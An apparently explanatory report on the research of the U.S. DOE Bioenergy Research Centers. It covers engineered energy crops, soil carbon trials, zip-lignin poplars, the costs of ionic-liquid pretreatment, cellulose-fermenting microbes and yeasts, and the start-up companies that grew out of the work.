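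The plants with the most oil also grew less and had less sugar in their juice. The researchers concluded that they would have to delay oil production until the stem had finished most of its growth. In 2022 DOE still described this delay as a future step, although CABBI had by then developed tools for controlling where engineered genes are active. In the field, CABBI's early designs made roughly 50 times as much oil as ordinary cane. Because ordinary cane makes almost none, oil per hectare is a more useful measure, but that figure is still preliminary.

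Each step with cane is slow because growers multiply it from pieces of stem. A single engineered plant has to go through several rounds of planting before it can supply a trial, let alone the 400 kilograms that CABBI sent for processing. The chemists could not test sugar and oil extraction on field-grown cane until there was enough of it, and the yeast team had to wait for the chemists.

Sorghum is faster to work with because it grows from seed and completes its life in one season. CABBI researchers at the University of Nebraska reported in 2025 that engineered sorghum in field plots contained up to about 5.5% oil in its leaves and 3.5% in its stems. Miscanthus is harder to improve because its main commercial type is a sterile hybrid, which breeders cannot cross. In 2022 CABBI researchers reported the first gene editing in miscanthus, which established the method but did not produce a better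 crop. They edited a gene for leaf colour so that successful changes would be easy to see.

### The Illinois miscanthus plots

For long-term yields of ordinary miscanthus, CABBI relied on plots that the University of Illinois had planted in 2008, before the center existed, when the oil company BP was paying for much of the university's bioenergy research. Young miscanthus died in the winters on these plots too, and the researchers had to replant in 2009 and again, in part, in 2010. CABBI (2023) reports that from 2008 to 2018 the perennial grasses yielded less than early predictions. After the drought of 2012 and 2013, miscanthus recovered once the team began applying nitrogen.

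The soil carbon measurements from these plots are the clearest example of findings that changed as the study continued. Kantola, Blanc-Betes and colleagues (2025) compared miscanthus, switchgrass and restored prairie with a maize-soybean rotation in *A 13-Year Record Indicates Differences in the Duration and Depth of Soil Carbon Accrual*.

| Last year of sampling | Soil carbon under miscanthus |
|---|---|
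| 2014 | No measurable change |
| 2016 | 20 tonnes per hectare more than in 2008 |
| 2021 | 5 tonnes per hectare more than in 2008 |

The first row is not strictly comparable, because the earlier researchers sampled only the top 30 centimetres of soil and the later ones sampled to a depth of one metre. The fall after 2016 is harder to dismiss. The soil under miscanthus lost about three-quarters of the carbon it had gained, although miscanthus grew more roots and rhizomes than any other crop in the trial. Kantola and colleagues suggest that fresh carbon from the roots may have stimulated microbes to consume older carbon deeper down. The exact size of the loss is uncertain, because the trial had only four main plots of each crop and soil carbon varies a lot from place to place.

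Restored prairie gained the most carbon, 2.5 tonnes per hectare a year up to 2016. After that the managers began burning the prairie instead of harvesting it and took it out of the study, so nobody knows whether it would have kept that carbon better than miscanthus. They ploughed up the switchgrass in 2019.

CABBI's newest soil results are more encouraging. *Mitigating the Soil Carbon Deficit of Annual Agriculture* (2026) compares soil under native prairie remnants, maize, and seven plantings of miscanthus and switchgrass across Illinois. The researchers also measured the change over five years under the two grasses. They conclude that these crops can rebuild soil carbon over time even when harvested every year. But all seven plantings were less than 11 years old, and the older plots had also looked good at that age, so the team has yet to show that the gains last.

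CABBI has also begun to measure yields outside research plots and has obtained the first yield-monitor data from commercial-scale miscanthus in the United States. *Yield From Iowa's First Commercial Miscanthus Fields* (Emran, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) examines how much yield varies from place to place and how that affects farmers' returns. Small plots on good, even ground can hide this variation. Researchers will have to keep measuring these fields and the young Illinois plantings into the 2030s to learn how they age, but CABBI's current award ends in 2027.

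## Turning plants into fuels and chemicals over successive awards

The centres' laboratory work has taken about as long as their field trials, even though it does not depend on trees growing. Each result removed one obstacle and exposed another, often in a different discipline. GLBRC's work on lignin, JBEI's on solvents and the Oak Ridge centres' on their preferred microbe all began under the first awards, while CABBI's work on yeasts began in 2017.

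### Weak links in lignin

Lignin is hard to break down partly because of how plants assemble it. Cells make small ring-shaped molecules called monolignols and export them to the cell wall, where enzymes turn them into radicals that react with each other and with the growing polymer. Most of the resulting bonds are ethers or links between carbon atoms, and breaking them takes harsh chemical treatment. But no enzyme controls the order of the units, so a plant will build other phenolic molecules into its lignin if they can form radicals.

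John Ralph, a biochemist at Wisconsin, wanted to use this looseness to put ester bonds into the polymer's backbone, because mild alkali cuts esters. He needed a building block with an ester in the middle and a reactive ring at each end, so that the polymer could grow from both ends. Monolignol ferulate, a monolignol joined to ferulic acid, has this structure, but poplars make only traces of it. In *Angelica sinensis*, a Chinese medicinal plant, Curtis Wilkerson at Michigan State University found an enzyme that makes it. The enzyme, feruloyl-CoA monolignol transferase (FMT), transfers ferulate from a carrier molecule to a monolignol. Shawn Mansfield at the University of British Columbia put the FMT gene into hybrid poplars, and Ralph's group devised tests to show that the new units were in the lignin. The team published the work in *Science* in 2014 and called the product zip-lignin.

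Wilkerson credits GLBRC with his collaboration with Ralph, saying in Eastman's *Poplars designed for deconstruction* that they would never have met without it. They met at a group retreat, when Wilkerson knew very little about lignin but had techniques from other projects that he thought might help. His praise is weak evidence because GLBRC funded him, though he is specific about what the centre provided.

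The engineered poplars grew normally and released more sugar after a mild alkaline treatment, which lasted three hours at 90°C in a solution of about a quarter of a gram of lye per litre (Unda, de Vries and colleagues, 2024, *Enhancing monolignol ferulate conjugate levels in poplar lignin via OsFMT1*). Ordinary poplar has about 0.3 milligrams of monolignol ferulate units per gram of lignin, according to the 2024 review *Synthetic-biology approach for plant lignocellulose engineering*. The engineered trees had five to seven times as much, but this was still only about 2 milligrams per gram, a small change to the lignin.

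Other groups then tried the wood in different processes. Paper chemists found that it needed milder cooking and yielded up to 1.41% more pulp, according to the Great Lakes Bioenergy Research Center's *Zip-lignin improves poplar processing*. In 2017 researchers tested it with three of the ionic liquids that JBEI was studying and got up to 23% more sugar than from ordinary poplar, as *Impact of lignin polymer backbone esters on ionic liquid pretreatment of poplar* reports. GLBRC and JBEI jointly funded another way of making zips, in which a bacterial gene leads the tree to build a different ester into its lignin. The Great Lakes Bioenergy Research Center's *Modified poplar with altered lignin composition is more valuable* describes the work, which appeared in 2022.

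To add more zips, Unda and colleagues replaced the angelica gene with one from rice, controlled by a sequence that is active when the tree makes lignin. Alkali released about 450 times as much ferulate from the best new trees as from ordinary ones, compared with 11 times for the best of the 2014 trees. A test that measures only units bound in lignin showed a smaller increase, with ferulate attached to 2.1% of the units released from ordinary lignin and to between 17% and 24% in five of the six new lines.

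Sugar release did not rise in proportion. Enzymes freed sugar from the new wood markedly faster at 4 and 24 hours, but by 48 hours they had freed only slightly more glucose than from ordinary poplar, and no more xylose. The final difference may be small partly because the researchers used ten times as much alkali as in 2014, which would also have helped the ordinary wood. Another possible explanation is that little of the ferulate joined the backbone at both ends. Unda and colleagues found no clear sign that it had, and they think most of it hangs off the side of the polymer, where cutting the ester removes a side group and leaves the chain whole. The extra side groups may still help by keeping lignin molecules from packing together. Faster release would let a refinery use smaller tanks or less enzyme, but would not produce much more fuel per tonne of wood.

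The researchers grew the zip-lignin poplars in a greenhouse for five months. No field trial of these trees seems to have appeared in the ten years after the *Science* paper. Greenhouse trees do not go dormant or face wind, poor soil and disease. The review *Lignin Engineering in Forest Trees* describes important differences between greenhouse and field results for other lignin changes.

Trials of those other changes show what a trial of zip-lignin might find. Ralph worked with Belgian and French groups on poplars in which they had turned down CCR, an enzyme plants need to make monolignols. The Great Lakes Bioenergy Research Center counts the field trial among its results. Wood from the most strongly affected trees gave up to 161% more ethanol, but those trees also grew less, and a mix of all the engineered trees gave only about 20% more. *Agronomic performance of Populus deltoides trees engineered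 for biofuel production* reports a separate trial of fourteen other kinds of easily digested poplar. They survived and grew well in the first year, though one year is a short time for a tree. Zip-lignin has a better chance of avoiding the growth penalty because the tree keeps most of its lignin, but testing this will require growing the trees outdoors for several seasons.

### Ionic liquids and the price of the solvent

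JBEI looked for a better solvent among ionic liquids, which are low-melting salts. Some of them dissolve wood because their negative ions form hydrogen bonds with the cellulose chains and pull the chains apart. Adding water makes the cellulose fall out of solution in a looser form that enzymes cut quickly, while much of the lignin stays dissolved. The treatment works on grass, wood and maize stalks and needs no pressure vessel. In JBEI's early designs, half an hour at 120°C was enough. But these solvents are expensive, and nobody had worked out what a whole refinery would cost.

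Klein-Marcuschamer, Simmons and Blanch (2011), in *Techno-economic analysis of a lignocellulosic ethanol biorefinery with ionic liquid pre-treatment*, modified an existing computer model of an ethanol refinery by replacing its acid pretreatment with an ionic liquid. They varied the solvent's price from $2.50 to $50 a kilogram, the weight ratio of solvent to biomass from 1 to 10, and the share of solvent recycled from 94% to 99.6%. They made optimistic assumptions about the rest of the plant so that any remaining problem would come from the solvent. They reported the result as the minimum selling price of ethanol, at which the refinery just earns its required return.

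The process was uneconomical with solvent at $50 a kilogram, because ethanol cost more than $6 a gallon even with the least solvent and the best recycling. With solvent at $2.50 a kilogram, ethanol cost less than $5 a gallon only if the refinery used no more than 2 kilograms of solvent per kilogram of biomass and recovered at least 97% of the solvent.

A rough formula shows why. The cost of lost solvent in each gallon is

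cost = B × r × (1 − R) × p

where B is the biomass needed for a gallon (about 15 kilograms in JBEI's later models), r is the ratio of solvent to biomass, R is the share recovered and p is the price per kilogram. With r = 1, R = 0.996 and p = $50, the loss comes to about $3 a gallon, which agrees with the model, where solvent made up almost half of a cost of over $6. At the $2.50 threshold (r = 2, R = 0.97) it is still about $2.25.

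Lowering the solvent ratio and improving recycling are equivalent in the formula, but not in the full model. A plant using 10 parts solvent and recycling 99.6% loses as much solvent as one using 1 part and recycling 96%, yet its ethanol costs over $1.25 a gallon more because it needs bigger tanks, more working capital and about six times as much power for mixing. The analysts therefore told the chemists to get a cheaper solvent first, then use less of it, and then work on recycling. They also found that each extra dollar a kilogram from selling lignin would cut the price of ethanol by about $1.50 a gallon, although they did not model how a large new supply of lignin would affect its price.

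Three years later, JBEI's engineers examined what obstacles would remain if the solvent problem were solved. In *Understanding cost drivers and economic potential of two variants of ionic liquid*, Konda, Shi and colleagues (2014) assumed a solvent price of $0.75 a kilogram and a recovery rate of 99.6%. They compared a water-wash process, which rinses the solvent out before adding commercial enzymes, with a one-pot process, which leaves the solvent in and uses heat-loving enzymes that tolerate it.

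When the researchers scaled up the laboratory recipes, with biomass making up 10% of the pretreatment mixture, ethanol cost $8.50 a gallon with the water-wash process and $33 with the one-pot process. Washing took about 150 kilograms of water for each kilogram of biomass, and the plant had to treat all of it. The one-pot process avoided the wash, but although the enzymes could tolerate the solvent, the yeast might not. The refinery therefore had to extract the sugar with another chemical that works only in strong alkali, release it with acid, and then neutralise the acid. The acid and alkali made up 57% of the yearly operating cost.

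Raising biomass to half of the mixture brought both processes down to about $6.30. The rest of the reduction came from improvements the researchers assumed.

| Analysis | Conditions | Water-wash process ($ a gallon) | One-pot process ($ a gallon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Solvent at $50 a kilogram, 99.6% recycled | Over 6 | Not modelled |
| 2011 | Solvent at $2.50, ratio of 2 or less, at least 97% recycled | Under 5 | Not modelled |
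| 2014 | Laboratory recipe, 10% biomass | 8.50 | 33 |
| 2014 | 50% biomass | 6.30 | 6.30 |
| 2014 | Also much less water, or 75% less acid and alkali | 5.10 | 4.70 |
| 2014 | Also 95% of the cellulose and hemicellulose turned into sugar | 4.50 | 4.10 |
| 2014 | Also lignin sold at $1,000 a tonne | 3.20 | 2.80 |
| 2016 | New solvent, yeast that also ferments xylose | Not given | About 2.80 |

The rows use dollars of slightly different years and are not a record of falling costs. The 2014 laboratory cases cost more than the 2011 ones because the engineers had dropped some of their earlier optimistic assumptions. The estimates were useful because they showed the chemists what to change. The chemists needed a solvent that worked in small amounts, with a lot of biomass and little water, and that did not harm enzymes or yeast.

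They found candidates in salts of choline, a nutrient, with amino acids. In *Transforming biomass conversion with ionic liquids*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2016) diluted these solvents to about 10% in water. At that strength, the solvents appear to work by extracting lignin so that enzymes can reach the cellulose, which stays undissolved. The team heated maize stalks in the liquid for three hours at 140°C, adjusted the acidity, and added commercial enzymes and then ordinary laboratory yeast to the same mixture. They added the biomass in batches because a single large load soaks up all the liquid and becomes too dry to stir.

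The ratio of solvent to biomass fell from about 3.6 to 0.3, and water use fell from as much as 20 kilograms per kilogram of stalks to 3. The ethanol concentration reached 41.1 grams per litre, just above the roughly 40 needed for efficient distillation. Xu and colleagues estimated that the process would cut a refinery's yearly operating cost by 40% compared with the older ionic-liquid process. They projected a price of about $2.80 a gallon if a better yeast also fermented the xylose.

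Five years after the first analysis, researchers had changed the solvent, the water use and the order of the steps, largely in line with the modelling results. JBEI had the economists, solvent chemists and fermentation scientists in one institute. Blake Simmons was an author of all three papers, and five of his colleagues were authors of two. This is some evidence that the centre's way of working helped, though the chemists might have moved to cheaper solvents anyway.

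The $2.80 figure is somewhat uncertain. The team ran the pretreatment in 50-millilitre tubes. Their yeast did not use the xylose and made about 44 gallons of ethanol per ton of stalks, a little over half the 80 gallons that DOE assumed in 2006. The model also assumes that the refinery recovers more than 99.9% of the solvent. By the formula above, with solvent at $2.50 a kilogram, the lost solvent would cost about a cent a gallon. At 97% recovery it would cost about 34 cents a gallon, which a refinery could perhaps absorb. With the older ratio of 3.6, the loss at 97% recovery would have cost about $4 a gallon.

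Recovering the solvent is harder in a one-pot process, because the solvent ends up mixed with lignin, salts and dead yeast. The acid that the team added to suit the enzymes also converts part of the solvent into a different salt, which a refinery would have to convert back before reuse. Researchers have tried pervaporation, which draws off the water as vapour through a membrane and leaves the solvent behind. But the cost model in *Efficient dehydration and recovery of ionic liquid after lignocellulosic processing using pervaporation* (2017) uses a biomass loading and sugar and ethanol yields projected for a mature plant.

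JBEI researchers and Berkeley Lab's pilot plant have since produced ethanol from wood residues in a vessel of several hundred litres, a result reported in 2021 that partly answers the objection about test tubes. The economics have improved less. *Challenges in Using Ionic Liquids for Cellulosic Ethanol Production* (2023) lists the remaining tasks as reducing dilution, enzyme use and processing time. *Recent Advances in the Use of Ionic Liquids and Deep Eutectic Solvents* (2025) still lists the solvent's cost, its recovery and reuse, and biomass loading among the hurdles. Klein-Marcuschamer and colleagues studied these same variables in 2011.

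Even $2.80 is nearly double the price of ordinary ethanol, which sells for about $1.50. JBEI now justifies the solvents more by their ability to handle any crop and by their use in making fuels and chemicals worth more than ethanol.

### One microbe for two jobs

BESC wanted to eliminate most of the pretreatment and all of the purchased enzymes. *Clostridium thermocellum*, a bacterium that lives without oxygen at about 60°C, digests cellulose with clusters of enzymes on its surface. Its enzymes work well at that temperature, so it avoids the problem DOE described in 2006, that enzymes work best at temperatures too high for yeasts. It makes some ethanol naturally, but it also turns much of the sugar into hydrogen and acetic, lactic and formic acids.

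Researchers first had to learn to edit the microbe's genes, which few people had managed when BESC opened. They deleted the genes for the unwanted products and grew the weakened strains for many generations until faster-growing ones took over. Slater and colleagues also cite 2011 BESC studies of mutants that tolerate more ethanol. One study traced the tolerance to a change in a single gene.

The reported results are easiest to compare by the share of cellulose that became ethanol. A gram of cellulose takes up water as it breaks down and yields 1.11 grams of glucose, which can make at most 0.57 grams of ethanol.

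| Year | Microbes | Cellulose supplied (g per litre) | Ethanol (g per litre) | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Engineered *C. thermocellum* with a second engineered bacterium | 92 | 38 | 73% |
| 2016 | One evolved strain of *C. thermocellum* | 60 | 22.4 | 66% |
| 2018 | One strain with genes from the second bacterium | 100 | 25 | 44% |

The last column is based on the cellulose put in, whereas the 2016 team's figure of 75% of the maximum counts only the sugar that the microbe used.

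The 2011 mixture did best because the partner, *Thermoanaerobacterium saccharolyticum*, produces ethanol very well, although it cannot digest cellulose by itself. It had made about 70 grams of ethanol per litre from simple sugars. Refinery operators would rather not keep two species in balance for weeks, so the researchers moved the partner's ethanol-making genes into *C. thermocellum*. This raised the single strain's ethanol production, but it levelled off at around 25 grams per litre, and adding more cellulose mostly left more of it undigested.

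Ethanol's toxicity alone does not explain the limit on production, because some evolved strains can grow with about 50 grams per litre of added ethanol, twice what the best strains make. CBI's researchers suspected the way the microbe breaks down sugar. Most organisms use ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, in an early step, which drives the whole pathway firmly forward. *C. thermocellum* uses a weaker energy source, pyrophosphate. This saves energy but keeps the pathway close to equilibrium, so a build-up of product can slow or reverse it. In 2022 a CBI team replaced this step with the ordinary one. Measurements inside the cell changed as the researchers had predicted, but the amount of ethanol stayed the same. At least one other limit remains, and nobody has identified it with certainty.

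This negative result is valuable because it took a team that could edit the microbe, trace labelled atoms through its metabolism and calculate the energy of each step. It came fifteen years into the work, and a three-year grant that promised higher ethanol production would have ended without achieving it.

All three experiments in the table used purified cellulose powder, which is easier to convert than real plants. In 2014 BESC researchers fed the engineered microbe switchgrass whose lignin their colleagues had altered. The microbe converted about 20% more of it than of ordinary switchgrass, and ethanol made up 90% of the products. The experiment combined two of the centre's projects, one on crops and one on microbes, that had begun separately.

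The most promising way to overcome the remaining resistance is to mill the plant material during fermentation. Researchers at Dartmouth College, a partner in both Oak Ridge centres, milled switchgrass while the microbe was digesting it. After five days the microbe had dissolved 88% of the carbohydrate, compared with 45% without milling and 81% after a hot-water pretreatment. Yeast stopped fermenting under the same milling, so the bacterium's ability to withstand it is an unplanned advantage. The group's 2017 cost analysis projected large savings from combining the microbe with milling, but it assumed yields and concentrations that the microbe has not reached.

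At 25 grams of ethanol per litre, a refinery has to heat about 120 litres of broth for every gallon of ethanol, while a maize distillery, at around 120 grams per litre, heats about 25 litres. *C. thermocellum* also breaks down hemicellulose but cannot naturally ferment the xylose this releases, so a refinery would need an added pathway or a partner microbe. Researchers would also have to show that milling the contents of a whole tank uses less energy than the pretreatment it replaces.

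CBI no longer wants to sell ethanol as car fuel but still has a use for it. Chemists have developed a catalyst that turns ethanol vapour containing more water than ethanol into hydrocarbons in one step. Most of the product suits gasoline, and some can go into jet fuel. The refinery saves money by not having to dry the ethanol, but it still has to concentrate the broth from 25 grams of ethanol per litre to about 40% first.

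### CABBI's yeasts and the automated laboratory

CABBI chose microbes with useful natural traits. Most microbes that make organic acids need a steady supply of alkali to keep the tank neutral, and the refinery then has to turn the resulting salt back into acid and dispose of the waste. The yeast *Issatchenkia orientalis* grows in strong acid, which makes both steps mostly unnecessary. *Rhodosporidium toruloides* naturally stores oil, so it has a large supply of the molecules from which cells build fats and related chemicals.

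Neither yeast had the genetic tools that are standard for baker's yeast, so the centre spent part of the first award building them. By 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, the centre had strains that made four target chemicals. The last column of the table below shows how much broth a refinery would have to process per kilogram of product.

| Chemical | Yeast | Concentration (g per litre) | Broth per kilogram (litres) |
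|---|---|---|---|
| Triacetic acid lactone | *R. toruloides* | 28 | 36 |
| 3-hydroxypropanoic acid, for making acrylic acid | *I. orientalis* | 19 | 53 |
| Citramalate, for making methacrylate plastics | *I. orientalis* | 6 | 167 |
| Fatty alcohols | *R. toruloides* | 3.7 | 270 |

The differences in concentration partly explain why CABBI's first cost study found only triacetic acid lactone to be near financial viability. A product can still succeed at a lower concentration if it is easy to separate or sells for more. The department did not give the yields on sugar or the production rates. Yield often determines whether a cheap chemical is viable, because sugar is the main expense.

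CABBI achieved a stronger result in 2023 with a fifth product, succinic acid, which manufacturers use in plastics and food. Its researchers engineered *I. orientalis* to make 109.5 grams per litre in a simple laboratory medium and 104.6 in sugarcane juice, at a pH of 3. In a pilot fermenter 300 times larger, they made 63.1 grams per litre and crystallised 64% of the acid directly from the broth. The pilot run received all its sugar at the start, while the laboratory runs received more along the way, so the larger tank does not explain the whole drop. The team's cost model, run with BioSTEAM software, suggested that a full-size plant would be profitable and would emit 34% to 90% less greenhouse gas than production from fossil sources.

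This is the closest CABBI has come to a commercial process, but the sugar came from cane juice, which needs no pretreatment or enzymes. A strain that does well on juice may do worse on sugar from stems, because breaking down the stems leaves acids and lignin fragments in the sugar. Even a working strain may not find enough buyers. BioAmber, which made succinic acid with yeast at a plant in Ontario, went bankrupt in 2018, when the world bought only tens of thousands of tonnes of the acid a year.

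CABBI's other long-term investment is iBioFAB, a laboratory at Illinois where robots assemble DNA, put it into cells, grow the cells and measure the product. Researchers call this process a design-build-test-learn cycle. Learning is usually the slow part because a person has to read the results and decide what to try next. In 2019 the Illinois group automated that decision with software called BioAutomata, which uses each round of results to predict which designs are likely to do well or would be most informative, then has the robots build and test them. In a test on bacteria that make lycopene, the red pigment in tomatoes, the system tried fewer than 1% of the possible versions of the pathway and beat random screening by 77%.

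The group extended the method to enzymes in 2025. The system used language models trained on protein sequences to propose changes, and it improved two enzymes over four rounds in four weeks, using fewer than 500 variants of each. One became 26 times as active at neutral pH. Neither enzyme makes a biofuel. The researchers chose them as demonstrations because their activity is quick and easy to measure.

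Robots can test hundreds of strains in wells that hold less than a millilitre, but oxygen, acidity and sugar behave differently there than in a large tank, so the best strain in a well may not be the best in a refinery. The method can also improve only traits that can be measured in a few hours. Testing a strain for a week in sugar from real stems is too slow, and CABBI also has to grow its cane first.

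## Moving results into companies

A better yeast or poplar gene affects fuel supply only if a company uses it. In May 2026 the DOE Bioenergy Research Centers reported that they had launched 29 start-ups and licensed or optioned hundreds of technologies, but they did not name the companies. The longest public list, with 15 companies, seems to be in the U.S. Department of Energy's 2018 ten-year retrospective.

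### From invention to pilot plant

Researchers first describe an invention to their employer in a confidential disclosure. The employer usually owns the invention even though DOE paid for the work, because federal law since 1980 has let universities and most laboratory contractors keep inventions made with public money. A technology transfer office then decides whether a patent is worth the cost. It must decide before the scientists publish, because most countries refuse to patent an invention that is already in print.

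An interested company may take an option, which gives it some months to test the invention while nobody else can buy the rights. If the tests go well, it takes a licence, which is permission to use the invention in return for fees, a share of sales or both. Sometimes no existing company will take the risk and the inventors start their own, often with the licence as its main asset.

A licensee has to show that a process that works in a flask also works in a large tank. Few start-ups can afford a pilot plant for this. Berkeley Lab runs one that outsiders can use, the Advanced Biofuels and Bioproducts Process Development Unit. Its *Collaborations* page lists start-ups, multinationals and the Bioenergy Research Centers among its partners.

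### What each centre did to speed it up

JBEI has the best-documented arrangements, which the U.S. Department of Energy describes in its *Technology Transition Case Study* (2015). Each JBEI partner owns what its own employees invent, but Berkeley Lab files the patents, negotiates the licences and signs nearly all the agreements. If each partner handled its own licensing, a company that wanted an enzyme invented by people at three institutions could need three contracts.

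JBEI can pay up to half the cost of a patent, and its senior scientists choose which patents to support after hearing from the inventors. Berkeley Lab keeps 15% of licence income to cover administration. Inventors share 35% of net royalties, whatever their own institution's policy. On $1 million of royalties with no other costs, Berkeley Lab would keep $150,000 and the inventors would share about $300,000.

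JBEI also paid for a half-time business manager from the start. In 2012 it merged that job with licensing, so one person followed each deal from first contact to signature, and by 2015 it was paying the whole salary. Berkeley Lab's *IPO Org Chart* (2025) still lists the post of commercialization director.

JBEI first offered companies memberships with three levels of benefits, but dropped the scheme after about two years because companies wanted to discuss particular projects. By 2015 it had signed 23 research agreements with industry.

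The other centres relied more on offices that already existed. The U.S. Department of Energy describes their arrangements in its 2022 update:

- GLBRC leaves its patents to the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, which manages the university's inventions, and to Michigan State's equivalent office.
- At CBI each partner protects its own inventions, and a council of their technology transfer staff reviews them and shares leads on possible licensees.
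- CABBI shares an affiliates programme with the Illinois laboratory that processed its oil-producing cane. Member companies get a first look at new technology at a yearly showcase.

JBEI had produced seven start-ups by 2017, GLBRC five and BESC three, with about the same federal funding. JBEI's single office and dedicated director may have helped, but so may its location near the San Francisco Bay Area's biotechnology investors and the experience of its chief executive, Jay Keasling, who had founded two companies before the institute existed. Three centres are too few to show how much each factor contributed.

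### Which companies they are

The first 15 rows of the table come from DOE's 2018 list. The last three companies probably belong to the 29, although DOE has not named them. That leaves 11 unidentified. "By 2017" means only that DOE had counted the company by then.

| Company | Centre | Started | Technology | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enchi | BESC | By 2017 | *C. thermocellum* that turns biomass into ethanol | Unknown |
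| Gate Fuels | BESC | By 2017 | Methyl ethyl ketone, a solvent, from biomass | Unknown |
| Vertimass | BESC | By 2014 | Catalyst that turns ethanol into petrol, diesel and jet fuel components | Unknown |
| Glucan Biorenewables | GLBRC | By 2017 | Plant-based solvent that splits biomass into three streams of chemicals | Unknown |
| Hyrax Energy | GLBRC | 2011 | Sugar from biomass | Closed 2018 |
| Kopess Biomass Solutions | GLBRC | By 2017 | Genes that control how plants make cellulose | Unknown |
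| Lactic Solutions | GLBRC | By 2017 | Bacteria that make ethanol instead of lactic acid | Acquired by Lallemand |
| Xylome | GLBRC | By 2017 | Yeasts that use hard-to-digest sugars | Unknown |
| Afingen | JBEI | 2014 | Fine control of crop genes | Unknown; on Berkeley Lab's 2026 list |
| Cascade Fluidics | JBEI | By 2017 | Machines that prepare laboratory samples | Unknown |
| Constructive Biology | JBEI | By 2017 | Specialty chemicals from sugar | Unknown |
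| Demetrix | JBEI | 2015 | Specialty chemicals from sugar | Unknown |
| Illium Technologies | JBEI | By 2017 | Ionic liquids made from lignin | Unknown |
| Lygos | JBEI | By 2012 | Industrial chemicals from sugar | Unknown; on Berkeley Lab's 2026 list |
| TeselaGen | JBEI | About 2011 | Software for designing DNA | Operating |
| Ansa Biotechnologies | Probably JBEI | 2018 | DNA made with enzymes | Probably operating |
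| Erg Bio | Probably JBEI | After 2017 | Raw material for fuels from biomass | Unknown; on Berkeley Lab's 2026 list |
| Terragia Biofuel | Probably CBI | After 2017 | Heat-loving bacteria that turn biomass into ethanol | Unknown since raising money in 2024 |

Many companies are listed as "unknown" because DOE does not seem to have published a follow-up. Being on Berkeley Lab's list of licensees and start-ups is weak evidence that a company is still trading. The total of 29 is the number of companies launched, so it presumably includes Hyrax, which closed eight years ago.

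The evidence that Ansa grew out of the centres' research is fairly strong. Two graduate students at JBEI published its method for synthesising DNA in 2018. Each enzyme molecule carries a single DNA letter, so it adds only one at a time. The students then founded the company, which closed a $68 million funding round, according to Berkeley Lab. Terragia's co-founder, Lee Lynd of Dartmouth, worked on *C. thermocellum* in both Oak Ridge centres, and the company uses bacteria of that kind.

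### Lygos changes its product

Lygos was the first company to come out of JBEI, according to Berkeley Lab, and Keasling was one of its five founders. It started from JBEI's work on polyketide synthases, large enzymes that build carbon chains piece by piece. Drug makers have used these enzymes for decades to produce antibiotics, as Voegele (2012) explains in *JBEI spins out Lygos to commercialize sugar-metabolizing microbes*. The founders wanted to redesign the enzymes to make ordinary industrial chemicals. When the company launched, it had made replacements for petrochemicals used in nylon, polyester and plastics, but only at laboratory scale, Brown (2012) reported.

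According to Berkeley Lab, Lygos's product by March 2015 was malonic acid, which manufacturers use in fragrances, drugs and coatings, and the company had made it at pilot scale with the lab's process unit. Cells can make malonic acid directly from malonyl-CoA, the small building block that polyketide synthases string together. Lygos could use what it knew about supplying malonyl-CoA and skip the harder job of redesigning the synthases. Avoiding cyanide, which the usual chemical route needs, gave the company a selling point besides price.

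An undated Berkeley Lab headline gives a figure of more than $50 million for Lygos, presumably the amount it has raised. In 2022 Lygos agreed to merge with Flexible Solutions, which makes biodegradable additives for farming and detergents, but the merger did not go through.

Lygos also appears in three separate counts of start-ups. DOE counts it for JBEI, and Berkeley Lab includes it among the more than 70 start-ups it credits to its technologies. The ERC Association's *New Small Businesses Formed to Boost the Use of Synthetic Biology* lists it among eight spin-offs from Synberc, a separate synthetic biology centre funded by the National Science Foundation. Each claim may be fair, because Keasling's group drew on all three institutions, but adding the tallies would count Lygos three times.

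### TeselaGen sells software back to the centre

JBEI's researchers had to join many pieces of DNA in the right order, and planning this by hand was slow and error-prone. Nathan Hillson wrote a program called j5 that plans the assembly and looks for the cheapest way to do it. He led JBEI's synthetic biology informatics group, according to Berkeley Lab's *The Agile BioFoundry* (2022). Berkeley Lab also records that he co-founded TeselaGen and was its chief scientific officer. TeselaGen's product is more clearly linked to the centre's research than that of any other company in the table.

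JBEI later became a customer. It has worked with the company since 2017 and signed a new five-year contract that runs through 2027, according to TeselaGen (2023). JBEI knows the product well, so its continued business is useful evidence that the software works. It is weaker evidence of commercial success, because the money comes from the same DOE programme that paid for the original research.

TeselaGen has since adapted to market demand. A banner on its site, above the old press release *DOE Renews Funding for Joint BioEnergy Institute at Berkeley Lab*, now advertises AI agents that help biologists design DNA libraries and laboratory protocols. Drug and agriculture companies need such tools as much as fuel researchers do, so TeselaGen could survive without a cellulosic fuel industry.

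### Hyrax closes

Hyrax Energy tried to sell cheap sugar to that industry. Its founder, Ronald Raines, was a chemist at Wisconsin whose group had found a way to get sugar out of maize stalks without enzymes. The group dissolved the stalks in an ionic liquid, used acid to cut the sugar chains, and added water gradually, which stopped the acid from destroying the sugar. In 2010 they reported recovering 70% to 80% of the sugars, and microbes grew well on the product.

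The method eliminated the cost of enzymes but still required solvent. In the year Hyrax started, JBEI's first cost model showed that a refinery using such solvents has to buy them cheaply and recover almost all of them. Hyrax also had to separate the sugar from a liquid in which it is highly soluble. Its likely customers were the cellulosic ethanol plants, most of which had shut by 2018. DOE gives no reason for the company's closure, but good laboratory yields would not have been enough without buyers.

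### Two companies that can sell to maize distillers

Lactic Solutions, also from GLBRC, had customers from the beginning. Stray bacteria get into the tanks of any ethanol distillery and turn some of the sugar into lactic acid, which wastes the sugar and slows the yeast. Distillers often control them with antibiotics. The company engineered the same kind of bacteria to make ethanol instead and take the contaminants' place in the tank. Lallemand, a Canadian firm that supplies yeast to distillers, bought the company. It is unclear whether Lallemand has started selling the bacteria.

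Vertimass licensed a catalyst from Oak Ridge in 2014 that turns ethanol into hydrocarbons, which avoids the limit on blending ethanol into petrol. DOE traces the company to BESC, where Charles Wyman, a Vertimass founder, worked on pretreatment. No commercial facility using the catalyst seems to have opened. The catalyst works on ethanol from any plant, so maize distillers could use it today, and any facility that does open will probably run on ethanol from maize kernels, the feedstock the centres set out to replace.

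### How much of it is fuel

Six of the 15 companies on DOE's list set out to make fuel or improve its production: Enchi, Gate Fuels, Vertimass, Hyrax, Lactic Solutions and Xylome. Gate Fuels is a borderline case because the methyl ethyl ketone it set out to make sells mainly as a solvent. None of the six appears to have sold fuel from lignocellulosic biomass in commercial quantities. Xylome has since promoted its yeast oil as a substitute for palm oil.

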